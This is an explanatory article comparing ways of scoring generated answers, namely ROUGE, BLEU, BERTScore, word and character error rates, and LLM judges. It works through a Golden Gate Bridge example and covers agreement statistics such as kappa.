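# Scoring generated answers: ROUGE, error rates and perplexity compared with language-model judges

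## What it takes to score a generated answer

Evaluators score the output of text-generating programs to compare systems or to check whether a new version improves on the last. When a program picks an option from a list, they can check its choice against an answer key. An answer key is much less useful for large language models, which produce text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time and mostly answer in their own sentences. For these answers, evaluators can apply a fixed formula, such as one that counts the words an answer shares with a correct one, or ask a second language model for a grade. Both methods are inexpensive substitutes for a person who reads the answer and decides whether it is right.

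Free text is hard to score because a right answer can take many forms, and a small change can make a right answer wrong. In *How Correct Is Your Answer?*, Yotkova, Kastreva and colleagues (2026) give the example of two people who are asked to name three cities in Europe and both answer correctly without naming any of the same cities. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Judge Should Know What Changed* that a two-word change of quantifier can alter the correct verdict on a claim, while rewriting a whole paragraph can leave it unchanged. A cut-off on the amount of editing therefore can't separate right answers from wrong ones.

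### One question and three answers

An evaluator scoring answers to the question "When did the Golden Gate Bridge open?" has a reference answer, which is a text treated as correct and usually written by a person. The generated texts being scored are called candidate answers.

| | Text | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Reference answer | "The bridge opened in 1937." | correct |
| Candidate A | "1937" | right and short |
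| Candidate B | "The bridge opened in 1957" | wrong, nearly a copy of the reference |
| Candidate C | "It opened to traffic in 1937, after four years of construction work" | right and long |

Anyone who knows the date can grade these answers in seconds. Only candidate B is wrong, though it differs from the reference by just one digit and a full stop. Yotkova and colleagues sort answers into eight classes from best to worst. A is "equivalent", with the same meaning in other words. C is "overinclusive-valid", a right answer with accurate extras, and ranks level with A or just below it. B is "contradictory", the bottom class. The classes between C and B cover partial answers, right answers with a false addition, and other mistakes.

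A human label is a person's verdict on a candidate, and evaluators usually check automatic scores against such labels. The label's meaning depends on what the person was asked to decide. For *CUS-QA*, a set of questions about Czechia, Slovakia and Ukraine, Libovický, Helcl and colleagues (2025) had two annotators check each answer for correctness, truthfulness, relevance and coherence, and counted a criterion as met only when both agreed. To be relevant, an answer had to contain only what the question asked for. Under those rules, Candidate C would pass on correctness but fail on relevance.

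References can be wrong too. *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation* (Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang, 2018) gives the example of a question about when a pregnant woman can first feel the fetus move, which had the false reference answer "37 to 41 weeks". Two systems gave the same answer and got a perfect score from the formula, though human graders marked it wrong.

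### Formulas and judges

A rule-based metric computes a score with a fixed formula, without a model's judgment. ROUGE, for example, counts the words and word sequences that a candidate answer shares with a reference. An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to grade, label or rank candidates. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) describes the judge's inputs as the item, a criterion and, optionally, a reference. The output is a score, label or ranking, sometimes with an explanation. Embedding metrics such as BERTScore fall between the two because they use a model to turn both texts into lists of numbers, then measure how similar the lists are.

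Perplexity measures how predictable a text is to a language model. Computing it requires running a model, but it still belongs with the rule-based metrics, because the model only supplies a probability for each token and a formula turns those probabilities into a score. The model does not judge whether the answer is right. Hu and Zhou (2024), in *Unveiling LLM Evaluation Focused on Metrics*, also group perplexity with ROUGE and BLEU, a word-overlap score from machine translation. They compute perplexity from the probabilities that a model gives to the tokens of the reference.

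*Automatic Evaluation of Healthcare LLMs Beyond Question-Answering* (2025) puts perplexity in its own category, separate from word overlap, semantic similarity and LLM judges. One reason to group perplexity with word counting instead is that they share a weakness, their dependence on exact wording. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) explains that a model can assign different probabilities to two phrasings of the same answer, and that rarer words raise perplexity.

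### Reliability and validity

Reliability is the extent to which repeated measurements of the same answer give the same score. Validity is the extent to which a score measures the quality it is supposed to measure. Chehbouni and colleagues take both ideas from measurement theory in the social sciences. They link reliability to random error, which makes results vary when someone repeats the same procedure, and validity to systematic error, or bias.

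An instrument can be stable without measuring what it is meant to measure. Chen and colleagues give the example of a thermometer stuck at one reading, which is perfectly stable but doesn't measure the temperature. A formula that ranked candidate B above candidate C on every run would be just as stable, but worthless as a test of correctness.

Validity also depends on the purpose of the score. Word count is a good measure of an answer's length but a poor measure of its truth. Similarly, an edit that only makes a text more formal should not change a verdict on accuracy, but it may well change a verdict on tone.

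Evaluators mostly argue that a metric is valid by showing that its scores correlate with human labels. Measurement theorists call this convergent validity, and the evidence is only as good as the labels. Chehbouni and colleagues cite a review of twenty years of human evaluation in text generation, which found that researchers defined their criteria inconsistently and sometimes not at all.

### Correlation, agreement and kappa

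"Going along with human labels" can mean several things, and the differences matter for reading almost any result in this field.

Correlation measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1. Pearson's *r* measures how closely the relation between the scores fits a straight line, and Spearman's ρ does the same with ranks. Kendall's τ is the number of item pairs that the two rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs (one common version adjusts for ties). None of these measures detects a constant difference in level. If one grader's marks are always one point below another's, their correlation is perfect even though none of their marks match. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a hypothetical judge that scores 0.3 points too low throughout. Its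 correlation with human scores is 0.95, but its kappa, a stricter measure, is only 0.45.

Raw agreement is simpler: the share of answers to which two graders give the same label. It misleads when one label dominates, because two graders who both use that label most of the time will often coincide by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each grader uses each label. The numerator is the agreement beyond chance. *Measuring agreement among several raters* explains that the denominator is what the numerator would be if the graders agreed perfectly. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance.

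Suppose 90 of 100 answers are right and a grader marks all 100 "right" without reading them. The grader agrees with the human labels on 90 answers, so *p*ₒ is 0.90. The humans use "right" 90% of the time and the grader 100%, so chance agreement on "right" is 0.9 × 1 = 0.90. Chance agreement on "wrong" is 0.1 × 0 = 0. Total chance agreement, *p*ₑ, is therefore also 0.90. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.90) / (1 − 0.90) = 0 despite the 90% agreement, because the grader's marks do not distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

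But kappa can be low even when graders agree on most labels. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), three domain experts agreed on 92.6% of their annotations but had a kappa of 0.067, because nearly every label was "correct". The paper therefore also reports an adjusted kappa of 0.853. With two labels, this adjustment sets *p*ₑ at 0.5, as if each grader tossed a fair coin, which is one of several definitions of chance in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*. The adjustment raises the score of careful experts, but it also raises the lazy grader's score, to (0.90 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.8. When almost all answers are right, neither version of kappa distinguishes careful grading from habit very well, and a test set with more wrong answers is the better remedy.

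With real judges, the gap between raw agreement and kappa can be wide. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, includes a study with raw agreement of 0.80 and a kappa of 0.59. In *Potential and Perils of Large Language Models as Judges* (2025), agreement between models and people reached 79%, but the kappas ranged from 0.34 to 0.44. Kappas from 0.41 to 0.60 are commonly called moderate, and those from 0.61 to 0.80 substantial.

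Agreement between people on the same task is a more useful yardstick. Libovický and colleagues report an average kappa between their annotators of 0.84 for correctness and 0.70 for relevance. Han and colleagues found 0.801 among people who compared answers with a reference.

### Ranking systems and scoring single answers

An evaluator may want to know which of two systems is better, or whether a particular answer is right. A metric can do well at the first task and badly at the second, so researchers report two kinds of correlation with human labels. *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?* (2026) gives formulas for both. To calculate the system-level correlation, researchers average each system's metric scores and human scores over all questions, then correlate the two sets of averages. To calculate the answer-level correlation, they correlate metric and human scores across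 the systems' answers to each question, then average the correlations over all questions. Some researchers instead pool all the answers and calculate one correlation.

Averaging explains most of the gap. Suppose a right answer deserves 1 and a wrong one 0, and a metric adds a normally distributed random error with a standard deviation of 0.5. About one answer in six then scores on the wrong side of 0.5, so single scores are a poor basis for decisions. Over 1,000 answers with independent errors, the standard deviation of the error in a system's average falls to about 0.016. The metric will then almost never rank two systems with true averages of 0.6 and 0.7 in the wrong order.

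Adding more questions does not cancel out a metric's bias. If the metric lowers every system's scores by the same amount, the ranking stays the same, but a metric that penalizes length will consistently lower the scores of a system that writes long answers like candidate C's.

Libovický and colleagues compared automatic scores with human correctness labels on their text questions, both across systems and on single answers. ROUGE-L, the version of ROUGE that uses the longest common subsequence, had a correlation of 0.833 with the labels across systems and 0.477 on single answers. An LLM judge reached 0.950 and 0.790. The comparison between levels is rough, because they use different correlation formulas and the system-level figures come from only a few systems, but the drop for ROUGE-L is large.

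Older work on question answering suggests where such a drop comes from. Chaganty and colleagues found that ROUGE-L tracked human judgment well across systems, while its correlation on the single answers of one system was 0.31. They then split 1,455 distinct responses by human verdict and by whether ROUGE-L exceeded 0.5:

| | ROUGE-L above 0.5 | ROUGE-L below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 19.6% | 56.0% |
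| Incorrect | 1.3% | 23.1% |

A high score was good evidence that a response was correct, but a low score was little evidence that it was wrong, since about 94% of the high-scoring responses and most of the low-scoring ones were correct. In translation into English, BLEU's correlation with human judgments was above 0.9 for systems but below 0.5 for single segments. *On conducting better validation studies of automatic metrics* (2019) proposes a similar explanation for this gap, which is that a metric may penalize bad output competently and still fail to tell average output from good.

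High system-level correlations are also partly due to easy comparisons. Any sensible metric will rank a very good system above a very poor one, but developers more often need to choose between two of similar quality. *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (Deutsch, Dror and Roth, 2022) tested ROUGE on only those pairs of summarization systems with the small score differences common in practice. Its best estimate of ROUGE's correlation with human judgment on these pairs was near 0.

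LLM judges, too, can agree weakly with people on individual answers and still rank systems much as people do. For *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) had five judges decide 4,000 contests from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote between the answers of two anonymous systems. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite agreed only weakly with the votes, with kappas of 0.27 and 0.30, no doubt partly because each contest had just one voter. Yet both ranked the nine systems almost as the voters did, with a τ of 0.889, which corresponds to 2 of the 36 pairs being in a different order. GPT-6 Luna had a kappa of 0.05 and a τ of 0.167, which corresponds to 15 pairs in a different order.

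Collecting more verdicts did not make Luna, the weaker judge, reliable. Han and Kim tested judges on 23 pairs of systems where humans clearly preferred one system. With 25 verdicts per pair, Haiku and Flash-Lite each reliably favored the system humans preferred in 22 of the pairs. Luna failed to do so in 16 pairs at every sample size they tried, up to 100 verdicts per pair.

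## ROUGE: counting shared words

Chin-Yew Lin introduced ROUGE (Recall-Oriented Understudy for Gisting Evaluation) in 2004 as a package for scoring machine-written summaries. It is based on the idea that a good summary should share many words with a human-written summary of the same text. Researchers now also use ROUGE for other generated text, including answers to questions. It still dominates summarization research, where *References Matter* (2025) found it in 79% of recent conference papers.

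### The formulas

ROUGE-N counts n-grams, which are runs of *n* consecutive words. ROUGE-1 counts single words, and ROUGE-2 counts pairs of neighboring words. The program lists the n-grams of the reference and of the candidate and counts how many match. A word that appears once in the reference can match only once, however often the candidate repeats it. Three scores follow from the count:

recall = matching n-grams / n-grams in the reference

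precision = matching n-grams / n-grams in the candidate

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Recall is the share of the reference that the candidate covers, and precision is the share of the candidate that also appears in the reference. F1 is their harmonic mean, which stays closer to the lower of the two than an ordinary average would. It equals twice the number of matches divided by the combined length of the two texts. ROUGE originally emphasized recall, as *Evaluation of Text Generation* (2020) notes, but many papers now report F1, so a "ROUGE score" without a label could be either recall or F1.

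ROUGE-L replaces n-grams with the longest common subsequence, the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Recall is the length of this subsequence divided by the number of words in the reference, and precision is its length divided by the number of words in the candidate. Some versions then combine precision *P* and recall *R* as (1 + β²)*PR* / (*R* + β²*P*). A β of 1 gives F1, and a larger β gives recall more weight.

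### The three answers scored

In lower case and without punctuation, the reference answer about the Golden Gate Bridge has five words: "the bridge opened in 1937".

| | Common subsequence | Precision | Recall | ROUGE-L F1 | ROUGE-2 F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (right, short) | 1 word | 1/1 = 1.00 | 1/5 = 0.20 | 0.33 | 0 |
| B (wrong) | 4 words | 4/5 = 0.80 | 4/5 = 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| C (right, long) | 3 words | 3/12 = 0.25 | 3/5 = 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.13 |

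Candidate C has twelve words, three of which ("opened", "in" and "1937") also occur in the reference. Its F1 is therefore 2 × 3 / (12 + 5) = 0.35. Candidate B has every word of the reference except the year, so it scores 0.80. ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L give the same values here because the shared words appear in the same order as in the reference, so B, the wrong answer, scores much higher than C on both.

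Evaluators who want a right-or-wrong verdict have to add a cut-off. Question-answering studies commonly use 0.3, which all three candidates pass. *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023), which introduced a way to estimate how unsure a model is of its answers, counted an answer as correct if its ROUGE-L was above 0.3. *SAFER* (2025) uses the same cut-off by default, on the grounds that correct answers to open questions can be phrased in many ways. Researchers have also used this cut-off to test hallucination detectors.

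The cut-off made more sense in its original setting. One of the two datasets in *Semantic Uncertainty* was TriviaQA, whose reference answers are mostly single words or very short phrases. Against the one-word reference "1937", candidate B would score 0 and fail, and a correct answer would pass if it had five words or fewer. The paper's findings also held when the researchers used exact matching or ROUGE-1 instead. Problems arise when evaluators apply the same cut-off to longer references or to chat models that answer in full sentences. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) argues that the right cut-off may vary with the model and the dataset, and uses an LLM judge instead.

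Raising the cut-off doesn't fix the problem in the example. At 0.7, only candidate B passes, and at 0.9 all three fail. *Adaptation with Self-Evaluation to Improve Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2023) describes this trade-off, in which a low cut-off accepts wrong answers and a high one rejects right answers. The researchers labeled 200 answers by hand, all with scores strictly between 0 and 1, and chose cut-offs of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 to catch at least 90% of the wrong ones. They were willing to reject some right answers because they had safety-critical uses in mind, where accepting a wrong answer does more harm.

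### Why right answers score low and wrong ones high

The best-known problem is paraphrase, because a program that only compares strings can't match different words that mean the same thing. *ROUGE 2.0* (Ganesan, 2018) gives the example of a phone review. The reference describes the phone as very lightweight, with a display that is bright and clear. One summary reads "Lightweight phone. Bright screen. Screen is very clear." It covers every point in the reference, yet its ROUGE-1 F1 is only 0.57, partly because "screen" does not match "display". With a synonym dictionary, the score rises to 0.67. Most of the remaining shortfall comes from small connecting words.

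Specialist language makes this worse. *Toward Guarantees for Clinical Reasoning in Vision Language Models via Formal Verification* (2026) treats "blunted costophrenic angle" and "trace pleural effusion" as clinically equivalent phrases in a chest report, but they share no words and would score 0 against each other. The seven models in that study had ROUGE-L scores between 0.02 and 0.09 on the section of the report that states the conclusion. These scores are a poor measure of how many conclusions were wrong, because a false conclusion and a well-paraphrased true one can both score near zero. Abbreviations and formatting differences cause the same problem in questions about tables, according to *TABQAWORLD* (2026).

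Wording can also give two systems different ROUGE scores when the part under study is the same. *Candidate-Constrained Retrieval-Augmented Generation for LongEval-RAG* (2026) compares systems that look up documents before they answer. Two of them used effectively the same retrieval method, so their ROUGE-L scores probably differed because they phrased the final answer differently. An evaluator who used those scores to compare retrieval would draw the wrong conclusion.

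ROUGE can also give a high score to an answer with a wrong number or name. It gives every word the same weight, so "the" counts as much as "1937", although only the year answers the question. Candidate B loses one match in five for its mistake, and the loss is smaller in a longer text. A fifty-word answer that copies the reference except for one wrong number scores 0.98. *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries* (2020) makes this point about summaries, where high overlap can hide a small change that makes a sentence false.

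Negation lowers the score even less. "The bridge never opened in 1937" contains the whole reference in order plus one extra word, so its ROUGE-L F1 is 0.91, higher than that of any of the three candidates. *Towards Neural Language Evaluators* (2019) lists this among the main faults of ROUGE and BLEU, along with high scores for scrambled sentences. Choosing a different variant can fix the scrambling problem, since "1937 in opened bridge the" gets a perfect ROUGE-1 but only 0.20 on ROUGE-L and 0 on ROUGE-2. It doesn't help with negation, because a single "not" or "never" leaves most of the word order intact.

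An answer can lose points for being too long as well as too short. When it is longer than the reference, each extra word lowers precision. Adding three words that aren't in the reference would lower candidate C's score to exactly 0.3, and it would no longer pass. In Ganesan's phone example, the second summary covers the same points as the short one but adds asides, such as a remark that the phone was a gift. Its recall is 0.69, but its precision is 0.20, so its F1 is only 0.31.

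When the answer is shorter than the reference, recall falls instead. *Towards Query-Agnostic RAG Evaluation via Query Coverage and Claim Verifiability* (2026) scores the answer "Paris" against "The capital of France is Paris" and gets a ROUGE-L of 0.29. This correct answer would fail at a threshold of 0.3. Candidate A, which is just as short, passes only because its reference has five words rather than six. It would also have failed if the reference had included "in May 1937".

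Some evaluators report recall so that long answers aren't penalized for extra words. *Towards Evolving Context Parameterization for Large Language Models* (2026) does so because its references are short, while models such as Qwen and Gemma tend to answer in full sentences. How well this works depends on the reference. Against the five-word reference, candidate B still has the highest recall. If the reference were simply "1937", recall would be 1 for A, 0 for B and 1 for C, which is correct for all three. But an answer that hedges, such as "1935, 1936, 1937 or 1938", would also get perfect recall.

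### What more references repair

Many of these problems are worse when there is only one reference, which is usual because references are expensive to collect. A single reference reflects one person's choice of words, and other people would word the same content differently. *References Matter* scored human summaries of the same document against each other in three datasets, and the average ROUGE-L was 28.5, 27.5 and 24.9 on a scale of 0 to 100. All three averages fall below a cut-off of 0.3 (30 on this scale), even though evaluators treat these summaries as correct.

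The choice of reference can also change which system ranks highest. In the same study, the researchers repeatedly drew different references for each document, ranked the summarization systems each time and compared the rankings. With one reference per document, the ROUGE rankings correlated only very weakly to moderately with each other, and some pairs correlated negatively. Correlation with human judgments tended to rise as the researchers added references.

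With several references, the software usually scores the candidate against each one and keeps the highest score, though it can also take the average. Suppose the evaluator adds "1937" and "It opened to traffic in 1937" as references for the bridge question. If the software keeps the highest score, candidate A rises from 0.33 to 1 and candidate C from 0.35 to 0.67, while candidate B stays at 0.80. B now ranks below A but still beats C, and adding more references can't lower its score, because a maximum never falls when another value is added. More references therefore help correct answers with unusual wording, but they don't penalize a wrong year or a negation. Averaging lowers B's score to 0.39, but C also scores 0.39.

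Best-match scoring also makes it easier to score well by luck. *RECOM* (Krishnappa, Das and colleagues, 2026) used human replies to open-ended questions on the Reddit forum r/AskReddit as references, with a median of 14 per question. Five models averaged between 16.7 and 21.8 on ROUGE-L. When the researchers scored each question's replies against an answer to a different question, the averages were still between 11.7 and 12.8, about two thirds of a typical real score.

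Every model in *RECOM* beat this random baseline, so ROUGE detected that the answers were on topic. It was much less useful for telling which model was better. The two models with the shortest answers, averaging 12 and 15 words, scored 21 to 22, and the three that averaged 27 to 33 words scored 17 to 18. The human replies averaged 19 words. Length may explain part of that ranking, though the models also differ in other ways.

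*When Do Tools and Planning Help Large Language Models Think?* (2026) marks an open-ended answer as correct if its best ROUGE-1 match with any reference is at least 0.27. A fixed cut-off like this is harder to defend when a question has many references, because each one gives an answer another chance to pass, whatever its quality. The paper recommends reporting a meaning-sensitive metric alongside ROUGE.

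### Where ROUGE is useful

Few other scores are as transparent as ROUGE. Anyone can see which words matched and check the result by hand, and a developer can investigate a drop in the score by comparing the two texts to find the missing words. ROUGE needs no model and takes very little compute. *References Matter* says it has stayed popular partly because it is reproducible and fairly easy to adapt to other languages.

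ROUGE works best when the answer should follow the reference closely or when answers are short, as *The illusion of a perfect metric* (2025) says of word-overlap metrics in general. Recall is then good at detecting missing content. If the reference read "The bridge opened in 1937. Construction took four years", an answer that stopped after the first sentence would have a recall of 5/9, or 0.56. A developer who expected a near-copy would know that something was missing, but if answers could be phrased freely, the same score could just as well come from a complete answer in other words.

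ROUGE can also help detect unwanted changes in a model's answers. *Towards Evolving Context Parameterization for Large Language Models* uses mean ROUGE-L recall on questions whose right answers should stay the same after an update to the model's information. The references are the same before and after the update, so a drop in recall suggests that the update has damaged something. A change in the model's style could also lower recall, so it is still worth reading a few of the answers.

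ROUGE is safer for comparing systems than as an absolute score. Ganesan argues that its faults matter much less when several systems do the same task and the aim is to measure each one's improvement over a baseline. That is reasonable for large differences between systems with a similar style, but much less so for small differences, given the near-zero correlation that Deutsch and colleagues estimated for closely matched systems.

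### The same answer in different software

The formulas don't define what counts as a word, and ROUGE packages define it differently. Funkquist, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2022) ran into this while building *CiteBench*, a benchmark for programs that write the sentences in which one scientific paper cites another. When they replaced the Hugging Face implementation of ROUGE with the files2rouge package, the ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L scores of the same generated texts rose by about 3 points on the 100-point scale.

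The main cause was stemming, which reduces words to a common stem so that "opened" matches "open". The files2rouge package stems by default, but the Hugging Face version does not. Funkquist and colleagues also found effects from tokenization (how the software splits text into words) and from removing stopwords (very common words such as "the" and "of").

A three-point difference is large in this setting, because the best trained model on the *CiteBench* datasets beat a baseline that copies the first three sentences of its input by only 3 to 5 points of ROUGE-L. If two papers used different packages, a reader comparing their scores could mistake the effect of a software setting for most of that improvement.

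The bridge example shows how such settings work on a small scale:

| Setting | A (right) | B (wrong) | C (right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower case, no punctuation | 0.33 | 0.80 | 0.35 |
| Split at spaces, punctuation kept | 0 | 0.80 | 0.24 |
| No punctuation; "the", "in", "it", "to", "after" and "of" removed | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.40 |

If the software splits the text only at spaces, the last word of the reference is "1937." with its full stop, which does not match "1937", so Candidate A loses its only match. Removing common words moves A above C. Stemming does not change the scores of these three candidates, but it would raise the score of the false answer "The bridge did not open in 1937" from 0.67 to 0.83.

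Even packages that aim to reproduce the original differ from it. Lin's Perl program had an option to remove about 600 stopwords. According to its description on PyPI, the public index of Python software, Google's rouge-score package leaves this option out, partly because the list included numbers and the names of days and months. Those words should not be removed when the question is about a date. Ganesan compared a Java version with the Perl original and found that the original seemed to add 1 to every count for n-grams longer than one word, which is not in the published formula. ROUGE-L also has a separate variant, ROUGE-Lsum, for texts of several sentences.

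Readers could allow for all this if papers named their software and settings, but most don't. *Automatic Metrics in Natural Language Generation* (Schmidtová, Mahamood and colleagues, 2024) examined 102 papers from two 2023 conferences and found no implementation details in 62.6% of those that used ROUGE. Max Grusky's *Rogue Scores* (2023) reviewed more than two thousand publications and found that most omitted information needed to reproduce their ROUGE scores. Many also relied on faulty packages that produce incorrect scores.

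### BLEU, METEOR and BERTScore

Three other metrics often appear alongside ROUGE, and each changes one part of the calculation. BLEU measures n-gram precision and multiplies it by a brevity penalty, so that a system can't score well by producing only a few safe words. This lowers scores for short texts. In *TABQAWORLD*, where the reference answers are short, ROUGE roughly tracked accuracy, but BLEU was much less consistent.

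METEOR aligns the words of the two texts and also matches words that share a stem or are synonyms, so it would give credit for "screen" in place of "display".

BERTScore, the embedding metric, does not use exact matching. It compares the two texts word by word, using numbers that also reflect the sentence around each word. This helps with paraphrase but not reliably with negation. *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems* (2023) describes an earlier test on sentence pairs in which BERTScore remained high when one sentence negated the other. High scores are also easy to misread as close agreement. In *RECOM*, the five models had BERTScore F1 values between 85.3 and 86.6 out of 100 when compared with human replies, but answers to unrelated questions scored only 1 to 3 points lower.

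## Word and character error rates: counting edits

Word error rate (WER) and character error rate (CER) measure how many word or character changes would turn one text into another, whereas ROUGE measures how much the texts share. WER is the standard score in speech recognition, where a recording has one correct transcript, apart from some variation in spelling and punctuation, and any other difference is a mistake. The formula works on any two texts, so an evaluator can also apply it to the answers about the Golden Gate Bridge.

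### Minimum edit distance

Both rates start from the minimum edit distance, or Levenshtein distance, which the Soviet mathematician Vladimir Levenshtein introduced in 1965. It is the smallest number of edits needed to turn the reference into the candidate, where each edit deletes, inserts or substitutes one word.

Programs compute the edit distance between two texts with dynamic programming. They solve small versions of the problem once, store the results and build larger solutions from them. Trying every alignment of the texts would take too long because, as Goldwater explains in teaching slides from the University of Edinburgh, the number of alignments grows exponentially with the texts' length. In the Stanford lecture slides *Minimum Edit Distance*, Jurafsky writes D(*i*, *j*) for the distance between the first *i* characters of one text and the first *j* characters of the other. The same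 definition works for words.

If one of the texts has no words yet, the distance is the length of the other, so D(*i*, 0) = *i* and D(0, *j*) = *j*. Every other value is the smallest of three sums:

D(*i* − 1, *j*) + 1, which deletes a reference word

D(*i*, *j* − 1) + 1, which inserts a candidate word

D(*i* − 1, *j* − 1) + 0 if the two current words match, or + 1 if one replaces the other

Candidate A has a single word, so its whole calculation fits in two rows. Each column adds one word of the reference.

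| | no words | the | bridge | opened | in | 1937 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no words | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 1937 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

The value in the bottom right corner is the smallest number of edits, which here is 4. The last words of the two texts match, so the program copies the 4 diagonally above. Coming from the left would give 4 + 1, and coming from above would give 5 + 1. The four edits are the deletions of "the", "bridge", "opened" and "in". For two texts of *m* and *n* words, the program fills in about *m* × *n* values, which is 60 for candidate C and takes a computer almost no time.

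The minimum number of edits is fixed, but more than one set of edits can reach it. Candidate C is ten edits away from the reference. One set keeps "opened", "in" and "1937" and uses one substitution, one deletion and eight insertions. Another keeps only "in" and "1937" and uses three substitutions and seven insertions. *A text-to-text Alignment Algorithm* (2025) has an example with 11 equally short sets of edits. A claim that one system "deletes more words" than another therefore depends partly on which set the software uses.

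### From edits to a rate

Word error rate divides the distance by the length of the reference:

WER = (*S* + *D* + *I*) / *N*

Here *S*, *D* and *I* are the numbers of substitutions, deletions and insertions, and *N* is the number of words in the reference. The US standards institute NIST gives the same formula for its speech recognition tests in *ASR Metrics*. CER applies the formula to characters instead of words. Software differs on whether spaces count as characters. They do in the table below, where the reference has 25 characters after capitals and punctuation are removed.

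| | Word edits | WER | Character edits | CER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (right, short) | 4 | 4/5 = 80% | 21 | 21/25 = 84% |
| B (wrong) | 1 | 1/5 = 20% | 1 | 1/25 = 4% |
| C (right, long) | 10 | 10/5 = 200% | more than 41 | over 164% |

Lower is better for both rates, so the wrong answer again gets the better score. CER makes the problem worse, because the error in B is only one digit out of 25 characters.

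Candidate C's rate of 200% is possible because WER has no upper limit. The reference has only five words to delete or replace, but the number of possible insertions is unlimited. C is seven words longer than the reference, which alone adds 140%. An empty answer would need five deletions and score 100%, so WER ranks it above candidate C. "100% minus WER" is also not a proper accuracy figure, since it can be negative.

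### One runaway output

In speech recognition, rates far above 100% usually come from a system that has malfunctioned. In *SpeechMapper*, Mohapatra, Zanon Boito and Calapodescu (2026) use a module to feed speech into an ordinary large language model, then ask the model to repeat what it received. For one recording, with the six-word transcript "her sister is ntombizenhlanhla amanda zuma", the model produced "her sister" over and over until it reached its output limit. The WER was 1,366.7%, or 82 edits on six words.

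Mohapatra and colleagues warn that a couple of such outputs can considerably inflate the average for a whole test set. Suppose a test has 100 recordings of six words each, and a system transcribes 99 of them perfectly but loops on the last, making 82 errors. Its WER is 82/600, or 13.7%. Another system that gets one word wrong in every second recording has a lower WER of 50/600, or 8.3%, even though it makes errors in 50 transcripts instead of one. The size of the penalty is also partly arbitrary, because a looping model stops only at the limit that the evaluator set. Halving the limit would roughly halve the number of errors from the same failure. Reporting a median or a separate count of runaway outputs would make the average easier to interpret.

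Language models also add text for other reasons. Given a recording of "paul an apostle not of men et cetera", the model continued the Bible verse, which gave it a word error rate of 212.5%. Even when the researchers gave Llama 3.1 the correct transcripts as text and asked for a copy, nine sentences had error rates above 200% because the model corrected or completed them.

### Normalizing the text first

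Before counting edits, evaluators usually normalize both texts to a standard form, at least by making them lowercase and removing punctuation. Without that step, candidate A would lose its only match, as it did with ROUGE, and its WER would rise from 80% to 100%.

Numbers are harder to score because a correct transcript can write them differently from the reference. "The bridge opened in nineteen thirty-seven" is correct, but it needs one substitution and two insertions, so its WER is 60%, three times that of candidate B with its wrong year. A normalizer that turns number words into digits lowers the rate to 0. Whether the year is written in digits or words also changes *N*. If the reference spelled out the year, it would have seven words instead of five, and one wrong word in the year would give a WER of 14% instead of 20%. The effect varies by language. In *The Hidden Cost of Digits*, Kacprzak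 and Fraś (2026) count one word for 1984 in German, three in English and six in French.

Many researchers use the normalizer that OpenAI published with its speech recognizer Whisper. For English, it expands contractions, standardizes spelling and converts number words. For other languages, it does little more than remove capitals and punctuation. Kacprzak and Fraś measured how unnormalized numbers affect WER on speeches from the Polish parliament. They compared two correct transcripts of the same recordings, one with numbers in words and one with numbers in digits, and found a WER of about 2.2% between them. A number normalizer they wrote for Polish reduced this to zero. Whisper's own WER on these recordings fell from 15.3% to 13.3% when they normalized the numbers in both its output and the reference transcript. They note that differences of this size are often larger than those between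 competing systems on popular benchmarks.

Normalization can change which system scores better. Kacprzak and Fraś tested Whisper on English recordings from the European Parliament, with references that spelled out numbers. Whisper prompted to write numbers as words had a slightly lower error rate than ordinary Whisper, 8.38% against 8.46%. After they normalized the numbers in the references and the transcripts, ordinary Whisper had the lower rate, 7.87% against 8.36%. The prompt had made transcription slightly worse, but before normalization this was hidden because the prompted output matched the format of the references.

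A normalizer can also introduce errors. Whisper's English version turns "It's twelve twenty-five" into "it is 1225" but "It's 12:25" into "it is 12 25", which gives a perfect transcript a word error rate of 66%. It also removes the commas from "One hundred, two, one, one" and joins the numbers into "10211", so the correct transcript "100, 2, 1, 1" has an error rate of 400%. *MGM-Omni* (2025) avoids some of these conversions when it checks synthetic speech by transcribing it. Since "5%" and "five percent" are both correct, it compares the transcript with both the original text and a normalized version, and keeps the lower rate.

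### Where one exact string is right

WER and CER suit tasks in which the wording is fixed in advance, mainly speech recognition but also text recognition, which turns a scanned page into characters. The system must reproduce existing words, so an extra word is an error even if it adds something true. CER is the natural choice for Chinese, which does not put spaces between words. Even when the wording is fixed, the rates depend on the quality of the reference. NIST notes that the human-made closed captions in one of its speech collections had a WER of 10.3%.

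A correct answer to an open question can be worded in many ways. If the reference is "The bridge opened in 1937", the correct answer "In 1937 the bridge opened" has a WER of 80%, because moving two words needs two deletions and two insertions. The false answer "The bridge never opened in 1937" has a WER of only 20%, for one insertion. As with ROUGE, more references would improve the scores of correct answers but would not penalize false ones.

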